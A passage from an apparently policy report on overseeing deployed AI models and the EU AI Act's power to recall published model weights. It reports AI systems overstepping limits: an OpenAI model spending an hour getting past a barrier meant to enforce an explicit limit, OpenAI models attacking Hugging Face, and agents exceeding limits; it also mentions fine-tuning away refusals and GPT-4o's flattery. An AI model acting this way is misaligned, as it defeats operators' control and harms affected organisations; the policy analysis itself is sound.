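Woodward and Rogoyski argue that OpenAI's models did what their operators had asked, and that the operators had not enforced any reliable limits. Their argument fits the GitHub incident less well. OpenAI had given that model an explicit limit, although the contest's rules contradicted it, and the model spent an hour getting past the barrier that should have enforced the limit. An operator therefore needs both a secure environment and a model that follows its instructions, and it depends partly on the developer for such a model.

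Monitoring customers is still useful despite these incidents, since Anthropic needed to watch its service to find GTG-1002. But because of these incidents, customers who rely on a provider for oversight should also ask who oversees the provider's own use of its models. Avoiding OpenAI's service would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models attacked it from outside.

### What an operator can see for itself

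An operator with good logs could handle much of this work. It can trace an employee who misuses the model. It can also follow all of an agent's actions, compare them with the agent's permissions, and stop the agent. If the operator keeps old versions, it can reverse a bad update without waiting for anyone.

Rare faults are harder for a small operator to find. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, a ministry with 1,000 conversations a day would see it about once every 100 days, and might dismiss it as a single odd answer. ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users, would produce at least 5,000 examples a week even if each user had only one conversation. Someone would still have to recognise the pattern, and OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows that a large amount of feedback can be misleading.

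An operator would also miss an attacker who spreads work over several organisations, because each organisation would see only part of it. Ministries that run the same model could reduce this problem by sharing descriptions of faults and suspicious behaviour while keeping the prompts private. They would need a common format and somebody to compare the reports, and some ministries might hesitate to admit an incident.

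Providers can also help by sharing warnings, as Anthropic did when it gave information about GTG-1002 to authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. After such a warning, a ministry that hosts its own model could search its logs for similar activity. A developer of open weights could send its users the same kind of notice, but only if it knows who they are. The developer would have no record of someone who downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a stranger's copy.

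## The EU's power to recall a model that has been downloaded

The European Union can now order a developer to try to get its model's weights back, though the developer will struggle if it does not know who holds them. The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and can be built into other developers' products. Most of the language models described so far fit that definition. The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have longer to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

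### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office usually starts by asking a provider for documents. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can test the model. *Article 92* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, allows it to request API access or the source code and to appoint independent experts.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that providers "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The Commission must give the provider a chance to respond before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

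Article 93 also lets the Commission ask for measures that reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The recall clause requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate", so on its wording the Commission could demand one without evaluating the model first. A provider would probably argue in court that such a recall was disproportionate.

It is less clear what a provider has to do to recall a model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall only for an AI system, which people use directly and which usually consists of a model and the software around it. Recall means "any measure aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, its removal from service or its deactivation. Withdrawal means stopping a system from reaching the market. If the same meanings apply to models, a provider withdraws a model by removing the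 weights from its download page and recalls it by trying to get existing copies deleted. The word "aiming" suggests that a provider who makes a serious attempt has complied, even if copies survive.

The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that both definitions stayed the same. Lawmakers did recognise the difficulty elsewhere. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. If users get around a system's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way the system was released, and the regulation gives "open-source releases" as an example. That passage concerns only the new ban, but an open-weights provider facing a recall order would have good reason to cite it.

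### Who has which duties

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers can still receive a recall order, although the European Commission's *Article 53* exempts them from the first two duties if the weights are public and the licence allows anyone to use, modify and share the model.

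The Commission interprets the exemption narrowly in its guidelines. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer loses it by charging for commercial use or by collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is collected strictly for security. The rule on personal data could affect Apertus, whose developers ask for contact details on its official page before people download the weights.

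The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models because of their abilities or impact (European Commission, *Article 51*). Training Apertus 70B took about two-thirds that many. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses (C ≈ 6 · N · D). Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would exceed the threshold with about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Apertus' 15 trillion.

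A provider of a systemic-risk model must also test it, report serious incidents, protect it against cyberattacks, and reduce the risks from its development, release or use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces most of these duties. The systemic-risk category may miss dangerous specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the current rules do not seem to cover ESM3, a biology model, even though such models could make bioweapons easier to develop.

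The Commission treats an organisation that fine-tunes someone else's model as a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It assumes the change is significant if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. If the organisation cannot estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. The new provider normally has to document only its own changes but, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, takes on all the systemic-risk duties if it modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit.

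| Role | Duties for the model | Duties for the AI system | Usual supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original provider | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary, with more for systemic risk | Only for systems it builds or uses | AI Office |
| Fine-tuner above the one-third limit | The same, mostly limited to its changes | Yes, if it builds or uses one | AI Office for the model, national authorities for most systems |
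| Fine-tuner below the limit | None | Yes, if it builds or uses one | National authorities |
| Operator that only runs the model | None | Yes, as the system's user and sometimes as its provider | National authorities |

The boundary between a model and a system is not always clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that gaps in the definitions make it uncertain who has which duties when several organisations contribute components.

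### Military and national security uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems put on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company carries out the work. When the French armed forces use Mistral's models only for defence, the Act therefore does not apply to those systems, but it does apply to L'Assistant, the chatbot for civil servants.

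The exclusion exempts the military system from the Act, but Mistral still has duties under the Act for a model it also sells to civilians. The Commission could order Mistral to recall that model, but the armed forces could lawfully keep using their copy.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an interior ministry uses one system for both counterterrorism and ordinary visa applications, the visa work is still covered by the Act. Governments also cannot escape the Act simply by calling a use national security, because the Court of Justice has attached numerous conditions to that argument in other fields, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out.

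### A ministry with an offline copy

Suppose a social affairs ministry in an EU country downloads an open-weight model the size of K3, which the Commission treats as a systemic risk. The ministry fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of benefit rules and old letters, then runs it on an offline server to draft replies to the public. A year later the AI Office finds that the model gives attackers serious help in breaking into power networks, and the Commission orders the developer to recall it.

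To carry out a recall, the developer would have to stop offering the weights in the EU and probably end its own API service there, ask download sites to remove their copies and warn the customers it knows about. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, even one based outside the EU, but collecting the fine from a company with no European assets would be harder. Article 93 does not cover the download sites unless they are providers themselves.

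The ministry has no duty to delete its copy. Its fine-tuning took about 6 × 104 billion × 100 million, or 6 × 10¹⁹, operations. The threshold for becoming a provider of the model is a third of 10²⁵ operations, more than 50,000 times as much. The Commission cannot send the ministry a recall order or fine it under Article 101. If the ministry got the weights from a site other than the developer's, it may not hear about the recall.

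The one-third limit measures how much compute a modification uses, not how dangerous the modification is. Qi, Zeng and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten examples, so an organisation could strip the safeguards from a systemic-risk model and stay far below the limit. The European Commission calls the limit an indicative criterion in its guidelines, which might leave room for exceptions. But it also reassures developers in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will not make them providers.

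The ministry does have duties for the system it built around the model, because it put that system into service under its own name and is therefore its provider as well as its user. A national authority would normally supervise the system. The AI Office does so only in certain cases, such as when the same company or group made both the system and the model. If the ministry broke the rules for AI systems, the national authority could order it to correct the system or, in a serious case, take it out of service. But recalling the model does not automatically make the ministry's system unlawful. The national authority would have to know the system existed and find its own grounds to act, possibly against a ministry of the same government.

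If the ministry's system also decided who receives benefits, it would probably count as "high-risk" and face much stricter requirements. The Omnibus postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027.

The EU has even less power over other copies. The Act places no duties on people who use AI privately, so someone running the model at home could ignore the recall. Defence ministries could also lawfully ignore it, and criminals would ignore it too. The recall would still make the model harder to find, though other sites could keep offering it, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

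### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office to prepare for enforcement, according to the Associated Press story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, published by KIRO 7. It also set up a panel of 60 independent experts, a complaints tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

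The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent two sets of formal information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in one set the office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, how they secure their models, use outside testers and monitor models after release. The office sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By October the Commission was reviewing replies, and it had also written to Chinese companies (Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)). Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

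In September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their limits, the Commission publicly reminded providers that it can restrict, withdraw or recall models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself. These could give it better evidence for a recall, since it would depend less on the providers' own tests.

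The ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover. The same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about such apps (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). It made those requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers the platforms that distribute the apps. A similar approach could help with downloaded models, because a download site can remove copies that the original developer does not control.

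As of early December, there were no public reports of a recall or a fine against a model provider, so nobody knows how the Commission would apply the word "recall" to published weights, or whether the Court of Justice would agree.

### Testing and delaying a release

Once weights are public, a recall works only if whoever holds them cooperates, so many proposals focus on the period before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly accepted standard for deciding when a developer should publish the weights of an advanced model. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, encourages developers of open weights to concentrate on safeguards before release because they cannot easily monitor the model afterwards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, while Meta has refused.

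The EU could go further and require an independent test before anyone publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model. The testers would also try to remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Articles 91 to 93 don't currently make a developer wait for the Commission's approval before publishing. Limiting the requirement to systemic-risk models would largely answer the common objection that compulsory testing would burden small developers and public projects, since Apertus and Sarvam's models are below the computing threshold and larger developers already have to test theirs. The harder problem, which also applied to OpenAI's tests, is that better tools may later make the same weights more dangerous.

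A developer could also offer a new model through an API before publishing its weights, and use that time to watch for misuse and repair faults while it could still withdraw the model. Moonshot AI announced K3 up to 11 days before it released the weights, and the British and American institutes published their cyber tests in between. A similar delay would probably have been long enough to reveal the flattery in GPT-4o, which users noticed within days. A rare fault or a careful group of attackers could take much longer to find.

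Delays are a drawback for customers who want independence, since they must rent the model from its provider in the meantime. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects more broadly that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Defenders, for example, would have to wait for weights they could inspect and adapt. But a delay of a few weeks matters little to most of them, given that open models already trail closed ones by several months. A delay of a year would be harder to justify, especially if foreign developers ignored it and Europeans could download their models anyway.

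### Duties for operators after a release

With a register of large deployments, the authorities would at least know whom to warn. It could start with organisations that run models on eight or more advanced chips, the minimum that K3 needs. That would cover the ministry in the example and leave out most hobbyists. Attackers would not register, and a list of ministries with faulty models would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The register could reduce that danger by storing only a contact address and the model's name, not what the model is used for, but it would still need good security. The Act already provides for an EU database of high-risk systems. Developers must also register some systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules because they pose no significant risk. The Omnibus simplified that registration, so lawmakers may be reluctant to add another requirement.

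Operators could also report serious incidents, because a provider that cannot see how customers use its model has little to report. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. An agent that nearly shut down a hospital network would not count, although a report of the near miss could help other hospitals. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* lets organisations that build on a model complain if its provider breaks the rules, but a model can have a dangerous fault even when its provider has followed them.

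Ministries would have less reason to hide an incident if the authority let them leave prompts out of their reports and promised not to base a fine on a quick report. Reports would also be more useful if the authority had a register of other operators, so that it could warn them.

Finally, a licence could require customers to install safety updates or stop using a recalled version. Google's rules for its air-gapped platform already require updates within set periods. But an open-weight developer could not check whether an offline customer had complied, and such a licence might not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. More importantly, it would restore the dependence that customers want to escape. A foreign government could pressure the developer to recall a model for political reasons, much as customers feared after the American order against Fable 5.

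A government could avoid that danger by giving the power to a domestic authority instead of the developer. If the authority confirmed a serious fault, the ministry would have 30 days to install a repair, restrict the model's use or explain in writing why it needed to keep using the model. If the danger was urgent, the authority could order the ministry to stop using the model immediately. This would work only if the authority had its own technical staff and was independent of the ministry. A government could introduce this rule for its own ministries, and for the armed forces, without waiting for the EU to change the Act.
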